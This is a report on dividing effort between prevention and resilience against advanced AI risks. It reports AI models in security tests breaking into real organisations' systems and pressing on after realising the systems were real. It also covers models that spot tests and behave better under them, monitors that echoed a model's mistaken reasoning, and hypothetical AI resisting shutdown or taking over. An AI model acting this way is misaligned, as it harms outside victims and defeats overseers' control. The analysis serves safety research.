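# Combining prevention and resilience against the risks of advanced AI

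## What do prevention and resilience mean when the risk is advanced AI?

Advanced AI loosely refers to AI systems that approach or exceed human abilities. There are two broad ways to reduce the risks of such systems. Prevention lowers the chance that a dangerous AI system, or a dangerous use of one, arises. Resilience is a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the harm if it comes anyway. For example, an AI company practises prevention when it trains its model to refuse requests for malicious code, and a hospital builds resilience when it keeps offline copies of its patient records. Those copies would be just as useful after a fire in the server room.

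Until recently, most work on the gravest AI risks went into prevention, but that has begun to change. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added societal resilience to the 2025 edition's three pillars of the field, which were risk assessment, safe development and the control of deployed systems. They did so because the growing number of incidents showed that efforts to prevent harm were not enough on their own. Hardly anyone proposes dropping prevention. The practical question is which measures a government or funder should choose together, and what share of money and effort each should get.

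### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse means using an AI system to do harm on purpose. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, chatbots have reinforced harmful beliefs and plans in psychologically vulnerable users, some of whom died by suicide.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An AI agent might, for example, copy itself to outside servers and defeat each attempt to shut it down. The severe cases that worry researchers are still hypothetical, and the term has no settled definition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define it narrowly, as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher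 (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts that wording but notes that other frameworks define it more broadly.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes an adversarial path to this outcome, in which a system deliberately undermines human control, from an accidental one, in which there is no opponent. For example, many AI agents might compete for energy or financial liquidity so fast that they exhaust it before a human can step in, or people might rely on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it. The distinction matters for resilience because an automatic circuit breaker, like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange, can end a runaway interaction between agents, but an adversary can study the circuit breaker and plan around it.

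The adversarial case usually starts from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its makers or users do not want. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong goal but was harmless. For misalignment to end in loss of control, a system would also need the ability to undermine oversight, and people would have to deploy it with enough access and authority to do damage. Experts disagree about how likely that combination is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that the necessary abilities will never appear or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

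These categories overlap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. It has its own heading here because a system that resists correction calls for different measures from one that merely breaks.

### Two ways to sort the measures

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies measures against extinction from any cause, including asteroids and pandemics, by the stage of a disaster at which they act. Prevention reduces the likelihood that a catastrophe starts. Response reduces the likelihood that a catastrophe becomes global once it has started. Resilience reduces the likelihood that a global catastrophe causes human extinction. A threat must get through all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of getting through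 each one. Engineers call this general idea of using several layers of protection defence in depth.

They also ask why each layer might fail. In one of their examples, a learning algorithm improves unexpectedly fast and produces an agent that kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Prevention fails because the few people who trigger the process do not foresee the harm. Response fails because the damage grows in one large step, which leaves few chances to intervene. Resilience is weak because the agent is deliberately trying to reach the survivors, so a shelter that would protect people from a virus is less useful against an agent that can anticipate it.

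Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, start from a causal chain instead. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Measures at the first two links are "capability-modifying": they change which AI systems exist and who can get hold of them. Measures at the last three links are adaptation. They take the capability and its spread as given and change society so that the same capability does less harm. Adaptation comes in three forms:

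- Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt.
- Defence accepts that the attempt will happen and reduces the initial harm.
- Remedy accepts the initial harm and limits what follows from it.

The two schemes classify some measures differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. A law that threatens prison for AI-assisted fraud is adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, because it leaves the AI model untouched, but prevention in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme, because it stops the harm from starting. Adaptation and prevention therefore overlap, and avoidance measures such as this law are both. Defence and remedy are the part of adaptation that overlaps with resilience.

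### One attack, from training to recovery

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to break into a hospital network and lock the patient records for ransom. Long before the group picks its target, a developer trains the model, which is good at finding flaws in software. The developer can test for that skill, train the model to refuse suspicious requests and harden it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Removing the skill altogether would also keep the hospital's own security staff from using it.

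The next step is release, when the developer can give a small group access first and widen it in stages. The developer can also keep the model on its own computers, where it can watch for abuse and close accounts. These measures do nothing if the criminals use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Estimates in the Singapore Consensus put such models three to twelve months behind the most advanced models.

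Once the group has a model, it looks for a victim. Avoidance at this point might mean agreements between police forces that make cross-border prosecution a real threat. It might also mean the hospital keeps staff names and contact details off the public web, so that convincing fake emails are harder to write.

Some emails arrive anyway. If the hospital requires a second proof of identity at login, a stolen password is not enough. The hospital also needs to patch its software quickly, because attackers can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it. There is now more to patch, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new AI models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

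If the intruders get in, they cannot move from the billing office to intensive care because the hospital has divided its network into sealed compartments. Automatic shutdown isolates the infected machines while backup systems take over critical work. Staff then rebuild the records from copies that were never connected to the network, without paying the ransom, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost. Finally, the hospital reports the attack to a body that can warn other hospitals about the same weakness.

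The labels on these steps are partly a matter of choice. The sealed compartments are a remedy if the initial harm is the break-in, but a defence if it is the locking of the records. It matters more that responsibility for the measures is split among an AI company, several police forces, a hospital's IT department and an insurer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience are diffuse, which gives each party a reason to spend too little on it.

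Prevention and resilience both reduce the expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. Prevention lowers the probability, and resilience mainly limits the damage. Resilience can also lower the probability, since criminals may leave hospitals alone if they expect to earn nothing from attacking them. Gruetzemacher suggests that the same could hold for an AI system considering a takeover, though this assumes that the system calculates its chances and can be deterred by poor ones. But resilience can also raise the probability if developers take more risks because they believe society can cope. Bernardi and colleagues warn against treating adaptation as a reason to take more risks.

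The risk of accidents is another argument for resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex technological systems will sometimes fail even when their operators are careful. Jackson concludes that preparing for failure can give a country a competitive advantage, because what counts in the long run is the gain from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

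### The climate parallel

Climate policy has long made a similar division, in which mitigation means cutting net greenhouse-gas emissions and adaptation means dealing with the warming that happens anyway. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the team behind *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, gives flood defences and changing crops as examples of adaptation. In the earlier-mentioned team's paper, Bernardi and colleagues compare capability modification to cutting emissions, and societal adaptation to climate adaptation. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but this figure describes what climate funders do and doesn't show what share would be right for AI.

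The comparison with climate change shows why a society would want both prevention and resilience, but it is less useful for explaining how they work. Emission cuts add up, because cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever does it. Restrictions on AI models add up less reliably. If one developer withholds a dangerous capability and another publishes it a few months later, the first has delayed its spread and perhaps achieved little else. The dispute over whether to restrict powerful models or prepare for their spread centres on how valuable that delay is. Adaptation is also harder for AI. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's role in causing harm is often far more indirect than that of emissions or smoking, and that the technology moves fast, so planners have less information and less time to act.

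### Two words with several meanings

"Mitigation" can mean nearly opposite things. In disaster planning it means lessening the harm that a hazardous event does, which is mostly resilience, while in climate policy it means cutting emissions, which is prevention. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the United Nations disaster-risk office, gives both meanings. AI researchers add to the confusion, as when the *International AI Safety Report* puts alignment research, clearly a preventive measure, under the heading "Mitigations". The word is best avoided outside climate policy.

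The meaning of "resilience" varies more. Some authors use it for a last line of defence and others for an entire strategy. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, want to measure it country by country. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks*, an article explaining a philanthropic fund's grants, first borrows the narrow sense from the three-layer scheme, then uses the word for almost anything that helps after a dangerous system is deployed, including shutdown mechanisms.

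| Source | What "resilience" covers |
|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe and survive in the long term |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Society's capacity to adapt: to identify AI risks, choose responses, carry them out and check the results |
| Gandhi and colleagues | A society's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity |
| Gruetzemacher | Advance preparation of infrastructure and institutions, separate from response and recovery |
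| Founders Pledge | Defences for the period between a dangerous system's deployment and an existential threat |
| Bengio, Clare and colleagues | The ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks |

This report uses the sense in the last row, which includes emergency response. Some measures could count as either prevention or resilience. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list this as resilience, but it is also prevention because it keeps a would-be attacker from getting started. Either label is fine as long as a budget doesn't count the same measure twice.

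### Why law belongs in the portfolio

Contracts, courts and liability rules can support both prevention and resilience, as can technical measures like software patches and backup generators. Much of the harm from advanced AI begins with somebody's choice, and law can influence that choice beforehand or deal with its consequences. Liability helps with prevention because a developer who expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful, while insurance and compensation add resilience by helping victims afterwards. But as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe, the fear of blame also gives people a motive to hide risks, so accountability has to be enforceable to do much good.

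Some more speculative proposals concern conflicts between humans and AI systems. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe war as a failure to reach a settlement that would be better for everybody. A misaligned system and the people who could shut it down might be in that position, each with something to lose by letting the other move first. Founders Pledge suggests guaranteeing even misaligned systems some resources, so that they have less to gain from a takeover. Enforceable rights to own property and make contracts could make that guarantee believable. They would count as prevention, since they aim to keep the conflict from starting. If a system were already contesting an order to switch it off, a court with a known procedure might settle the matter with less harm than force would, which would count as resilience. Both ideas need an AI system that responds to incentives and has reason to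 think that humans will keep their side of the bargain. Neither would help with an accidental loss of control, where there is nobody to bargain with.

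## How well has each kind of measure worked so far?

There is little evidence so far on how well either kind of measure works. Prevention failed publicly several times in 2026, mostly while companies and governments were testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and the investigations afterwards produced unusually detailed evidence. Few real shocks from AI have tested resilience outside cybersecurity, so most of what researchers know about it comes from disasters unrelated to AI. Success is also harder to see than failure. If a model refuses to help a would-be attacker, for example, nobody learns whether the attack would have worked.

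### Models that left their test environments

Developers test how well a model can hack with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They switch off the safeguards that would normally block hacking, because otherwise the test would measure the safeguards. They rely on isolation instead, so the practice network should have no route to the internet.

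In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which a misconfiguration gave a model internet access during an exercise, although it had been told that it had none, and the model broke into systems belonging to real organisations. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic has studied the fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, less closely.

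Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the cases as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that everything was a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in the September review, after an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, favouring whatever let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

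At least three preventive measures failed together in these incidents. The isolation was faulty, the model's training did not make it stop, and the audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. The safeguards on public models were off, so the incidents are not evidence against those safeguards.

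Anthropic checked afterwards whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters that block hacking in Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have stopped all three, and the filter on its autonomous coding tools would have stopped two. New monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly wrote that the environment was simulated, and the monitors came to treat it as simulated too. These checks were easier than a real test because Anthropic already knew what to look for.

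Newer models did better, though not well, in a simulated version of the capture-the-flag task. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to say how often they would act harmfully on a real network.

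The rate of such failures is also hard to estimate. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so using that total would understate the failure rate in hacking tests. A fairer basis is the roughly 141,000 transcripts in the first search, which covered hacking tests where Anthropic thought the model might have reached the internet. However, that search missed a batch that included the fourth incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

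Google, Meta and OpenAI had similar accidents that summer, when their models reached real systems during security tests, according to the news report *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment, which was a different kind of failure from Anthropic's. In most of the incidents across the four companies, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Better security on the systems they reached would probably have stopped some of these incidents, even with no change to the models.

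### Monitoring is getting harder

If a model may misbehave when the safeguards around it fail, someone has to notice in time. Developers commonly have a second AI model review the first one's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes as it works), or both. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

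AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of this kind of oversight were likely to erode. Its December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that tests of models before release now show several of the properties that such oversight needs weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

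A related problem is that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues noted this trend in February and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Models may behave better when they detect signs of a test, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

AISI's results are good evidence of a trend, because the institute examines successive models before their public release. The results do not show how often monitors miss harmful actions in ordinary use, and monitors can still catch most of those that matter even as a system becomes harder to monitor. AISI describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. One limit, shown by the Mythos 5 incident, is that a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes.

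### What is known about resilience in general

Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". They sort the measures by what each does in a shock. In a biological attack, for instance, screening DNA orders helps a society resist, quarantines help it absorb the impact, stockpiled vaccines help it recover, and stronger international rules help it adapt. Some measures are fairly mature, such as the procedures that organisations follow after a cyberattack. Others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence that most of the measures work against AI risks in particular.

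The case for resilience measures rests largely on analogy with disasters, climate and health, where research suggests that such measures reduce vulnerability and improve recovery. The analogy is strong where the harm is the same whatever caused it, as when a hospital is locked out of its records. It is weaker where an AI attacker would be faster or more persistent than any threat the measure has been used against.

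Testing measures one at a time can also mislead. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because damaged road and rail links kept staff from getting to work. An exercise limited to the airport would not have revealed this problem. Some of the available figures also measure confidence rather than performance. In one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, the World Economic Forum asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought they were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

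### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If there is a match, staff review the order and can refuse it. Screening is useful against AI misuse, regardless of which model was used, because a person who gets a dangerous design from an AI model still needs the physical material.

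Companies first adopted screening voluntarily. In 2009 several large manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. But a buyer can look for a supplier outside a voluntary scheme. Governments can make this less likely by requiring laboratories to buy only from companies that screen, though not all governments do. In a 2025 review of Australia's preparedness, Gandhi and colleagues listed screening of chemical and biological purchases among the measures the country might benefit from implementing.

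In the best-known test of screening against AI, also from 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer, then checked whether screening software still recognised the genes for them. Many of the redesigned versions got through. After software makers updated their products, the software caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so no one knows how many of the missed versions would have been harmful. The test also covered only the software, which cannot stop orders placed with companies that don't use it.

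This was a rare case in which defenders found a gap and closed much of it before any known attack. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

### Cyber defence

There is much more evidence on cyber defence. Most organisations already have some of the defences from the hospital example, and the question is whether these work against a capable AI attacker.

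AISI tested this with a cyber range, a simulated company network for practice attacks. Its earlier ranges contained a deliberately weak path for the model to find, but the new one, Zero Energy, had none and used stronger security controls. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes three OpenAI models' attempts to break in without human help.

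| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin recounts that the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

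This is strong evidence that good preventive security on its own no longer keeps out the best models. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to a real company, because the models ran with their safeguards off and a setup error gave them a head start. Twelve successes on one network show that the model can beat that network reliably, but they are little evidence of what share of other networks it would beat.

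Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network, which is the biggest gap in the test. In a real company, a failed login or an odd burst of traffic may set off an alert, and staff can then disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password. An attacker who wants to avoid this has to try fewer things and move more slowly. The test therefore doesn't show how many alerts the models would have set off, whether a competent team would have caught them, or whether they could have got back in after losing access. The median attack took 15 hours, so a team that responds within an hour would interrupt it near its start, but a firm that doesn't check its alerts over the weekend might discover it only after it had ended.

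AISI staff have long known about this problem. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) named poor representation of defensive monitoring as a weakness of ordinary capture-the-flag tests and described ranges with defensive tools as an improvement. But these tools are only part of a defence if nobody acts on their alarms.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of early November, the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Up to that point, defenders seemed to be using the time well.

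Three weeks later the situation was worse. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI was making attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, partly because capable open models cost so little. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. This suggests that established defences still work where organisations apply them, and that AI-assisted attacks mostly harm organisations that do not. However, the evidence comes from organisations that noticed an attack and reported it, so it is a poor guide to how many attacks their defences stopped.

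AI can help defenders too. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in a staging version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The result is more persuasive than an exercise because the system was real, but engineers and security staff worked alongside the models, so it is unclear how much the models would have achieved alone. Bengio and colleagues also mention that Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly foiled attempts to exploit a software vulnerability in 2025.

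The same ability to find flaws helps attackers, and they may be able to use it sooner. Martin reports an argument by the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One plausible reason is that defenders' mistakes can have worse consequences. An AI agent that wrongly shuts down part of a hospital network may harm patients, while an attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again.

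### Incident response

Incident response begins when somebody notices that something has gone wrong. The people responsible then contain the damage, warn those affected, look for the cause and change whatever allowed the incident to happen. Cybersecurity teams have practised these steps for decades, and the test incidents of 2026 gave AI developers and AISI a chance to try them on their own systems.

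AISI also had an incident, during a hacking test in which it had deliberately given AI agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people and systems outside their task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and dates AISI's report to August 4. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute responded by pausing its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightening its controls on internet access, introducing real-time monitoring, and reassessing how it designs its tests. It was able to resume most of its evaluation work by October 1.

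Anthropic also notified everyone affected and published its findings, but it was slow to discover the problem. It missed the January 2026 incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 in its first search and didn't identify it until August. The intrusions took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A good response plan would have made little difference to the victims in January, because nobody knew about the incident.

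These cases were also fairly easy tests. In each run of Anthropic's four incidents, a single copy of the model stuck to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done. Investigators could reconstruct events from complete records. A system that concealed its actions or spread to other computers would be much harder to contain, and the 2026 incidents are little guide to how well anyone would contain it.

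### Measuring resilience before a shock

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to estimate a country's resilience before a damaging shock reveals it. An assessor chooses a risk and collects indicators of three things: vulnerability, or the background conditions that make a society easier to harm; coping capacity, or the resources available right after a shock; and adaptive capacity, or the policies that reduce the risk over the longer term. The data can come from public statistics, questionnaires for local officials, or outside experts. The result can be a score or a label such as "high readiness".

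| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population health and density; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident tracking; supply of security professionals; share of systems with current patches | Emergency health plans; specialist training for medics; stockpiles of treatments |
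| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff; protection of critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA purchases; long-term preparedness planning |

An AI company could use the results to set stricter safeguards where a society is poorly prepared, and a government could use them to decide what to fix first. But many of the indicators are stand-ins for things that are hard to count. For example, Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals from its number of GitHub users. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and many of its users have no experience in cybersecurity.

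Gandhi and colleagues have applied their framework to Australia in a preliminary way, using public data and without attempting an overall score. Besides the gap in screening, they found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, the supply of cybersecurity workers and the government's own security practices. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because there was no agreed standard to compare it with. Many of their sources were international rankings, which can place one country above another even if neither is well prepared. They found a detailed public index for health security, but none with equally useful detail for cybersecurity.

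The framework also gives only a snapshot of conditions that keep changing, and there is little evidence on how much weight each indicator deserves. A country could therefore improve its score without becoming much safer, for instance by writing an emergency plan that its hospitals never rehearse. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control as a third risk but left it out because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it.

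## How should a fixed budget be divided between prevention and resilience?

Economists have studied a version of this question since the 1970s. The usual starting point, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972), distinguishes self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. Self-insurance in this sense does not involve an insurance policy. For a company worried about cyberattacks, *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) counts firewalls and staff training as self-protection, and backups and disaster recovery as self-insurance. Self-protection corresponds to prevention, and self-insurance to the part of resilience that limits damage.

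### The allocation rule

Suppose a government spends x on prevention and y on resilience, out of a total budget B. The probability of a disaster, p(x), falls as x rises, and the damage it would do, L(y), falls as y rises. The government wants to minimize the expected loss, p(x) × L(y).

Because the two quantities multiply, a 1% cut in either one reduces the expected loss by 1%. The government should therefore compare the percentage cuts that the next dollar would buy. If a dollar buys a larger percentage cut in the probability than in the damage, it should go to prevention. When both sides get some money, the best split is one where the two percentages are equal:

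−p′(x) / p(x) = −L′(y) / L(y)

Here p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as spending on prevention rises, and L′(y) is the rate at which the damage changes as spending on resilience rises. Both are negative, so the minus signs make them positive rates of reduction. Differentiating the expected loss, p(x) × L(B − x), with respect to x gives p′(x)L(y) − p(x)L′(y), where y = B − x. Setting this to zero and dividing by p(x)L(y) gives the equation above.

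The best split therefore doesn't depend on the starting level of risk. If one expert thinks a disaster is twice as likely as another does at every level of spending, p and p′ both double and their ratio stays the same. So people who disagree about how likely an AI disaster is can still agree on the split, as long as they agree on what percentage of the risk each measure would remove. They would still disagree about how large the budget should be, which is a question for cost-benefit studies.

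### A worked example

Suppose the government has $4 billion to spend. If it spends nothing, there is a 20% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, so the expected loss is $20 billion. These numbers are invented, as are the formulas for what the money would achieve, with x, y and L in billions of dollars:

p(x) = 0.02 + 0.18e^(−x)

L(y) = 20 + 80e^(−y)

However much the government spends, it cannot reduce the probability below 2% or the damage below $20 billion. Each additional billion removes about 63% of what remains above that minimum, so the first billion spent on prevention cuts the probability from 20% to 8.6%, and the second cuts it to 4.4%.

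| Prevention ($bn) | Resilience ($bn) | Probability | Damage ($bn) | Expected loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.3% | 100 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.9% | 49.4 | 1.43 |
| 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.6% | 36.2 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.4% | 30.8 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 3 | 8.6% | 24.0 | 2.07 |
| 0 | 4 | 20% | 21.5 | 4.29 |

The best split is about $2.4 billion for prevention and $1.6 billion for resilience. At that point, another $10 million would cut the expected loss by about 0.45%, whether it went to prevention or resilience. If the government had put everything into prevention, another $10 million of prevention would cut the expected loss by only 0.14%, while the first $10 million of resilience would cut it by 0.8%.

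A small error in the split makes little difference. The expected loss stays within 10% of the minimum if resilience gets between about 25% and 55% of the budget. It rises much more if either prevention or resilience gets nothing.

A mix is best in this example only because returns diminish on both sides. The example assumes no risk aversion, so a certain loss of $1 billion counts the same as a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. Giving extra weight to large losses shifts money towards resilience. If a disaster twice as large counts as four times as bad, the best split becomes about $1.8 billion for prevention and $2.2 billion for resilience. Earlier research that Chong summarises also found that greater risk aversion increases self-insurance (reducing the size of a loss) more reliably than self-protection (reducing its probability). One reason is that prevention makes the worst outcome slightly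 worse, because the money spent on it is wasted if the disaster happens anyway.

### When most of the damage is permanent

Now suppose that preparation can avoid very little of the damage:

L(y) = 90 + 10e^(−y)

The disaster still costs $100 billion if nobody prepares, but no amount of preparation brings that below $90 billion. The first $10 million of resilience now cuts the expected loss by only 0.1%, while another $10 million of prevention would cut it by 0.14% even after prevention has received the full $4 billion. All the money should therefore go to prevention, which gives an expected loss of $2.33 billion, compared with $3.34 billion under the earlier split. Resilience should get some of the money only if the budget exceeds about $4.4 billion.

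The worst AI disasters might be of this kind. If humans permanently lost control of AI systems, or died out, there would be little left to repair. Money is also a poor measure of such losses. Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory dealt with goods with a market price, and that no similar theory existed for irreplaceable things.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both researchers at the US Federal Reserve, make a stronger claim about AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that nothing can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. They break expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how far the harm spreads. Instead of dividing a fixed budget, they look for the cheapest set of controls that keeps harm within set limits. In one example, the average financial harm in the worst 1% of an agent's work sessions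 must stay below $2,500. In their worst scenario, about 0.6% of all sessions include an irreversible action that costs at least $50,000. These sessions keep the average for the worst 1% above $29,000, even if human review and the ability to undo mistakes eliminate every other harm. The average falls within the limit only if the agent is unable to take the irreversible action.

This conclusion follows from Nagaraj and Lee's explicit assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action. The assumption is reasonable if an agent can delete a database in a fraction of a second, but less so if the agent has to wait for a person to approve each large payment. Even if the assumption holds and prevention is indispensable, more than half the cost of their cheapest solution goes to review and to making actions reversible, because the agent also does plenty of harm that people can catch or undo.

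One split for all of AI risk therefore makes little sense, because hospitals can recover from most ransomware attacks but nobody could recover from a permanent loss of control. A planner could work out the best split for each risk and then decide how much to give each one. The second step compares reductions in expected loss in dollars instead of percentages, because the expected losses from separate risks add up. Halving a $10 billion expected loss is worth ten times as much as halving a $1 billion one. When a measure helps against several risks, as backup power for hospitals does, the planner should count all of those benefits.

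### Three layers of defence

The same reasoning works for more than two factors. In the scheme of prevention, response and resilience described earlier, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of human extinction from a given risk as:

p = c × g × e

Here c, g and e are the chances that the risk gets past prevention, response and resilience in turn. Extinction is a loss of fixed size, so response and resilience work by making it less likely.

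They advise asking how many times the available money could halve each probability. If c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 2%, the probability of extinction is 0.1%. Lowering e by one percentage point halves that probability, while lowering c by one percentage point reduces it by only a tenth. A planner who compared percentage points would rate the two improvements equally.

A layer should get nothing if its probability of failing is close to 100% and very hard to lower. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. People might deflect it beforehand or store food to survive the aftermath, but once it hits there may be no way to keep the catastrophe from becoming global, so the money should go to prevention and resilience. In their AI scenario, the damage grows in one large step and an agent then pursues the survivors, so g and e might both be near 100% and hard to lower. If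 they are, most of the money belongs in prevention.

When every layer has a decent chance of working, they recommend funding all three, but only if the total budget is fairly large. In the worked example above, prevention has the better return at first, so it should receive all of the first $810 million. After that, resilience becomes equally worthwhile, and each further dollar should be split equally between the two. A small charity might therefore be right to fund only one kind of measure, especially if others are already paying for the rest.

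The formula also covers only extinction. Halving c halves the number of catastrophes of every size, but halving e doesn't help the victims of a catastrophe that humanity survives. Someone who also cares about smaller disasters should therefore give more weight to the earlier layers than the formula does. The probabilities must also be conditional on the earlier layers having failed, because a single weakness can defeat several layers at once.

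### When a mix is the wrong choice

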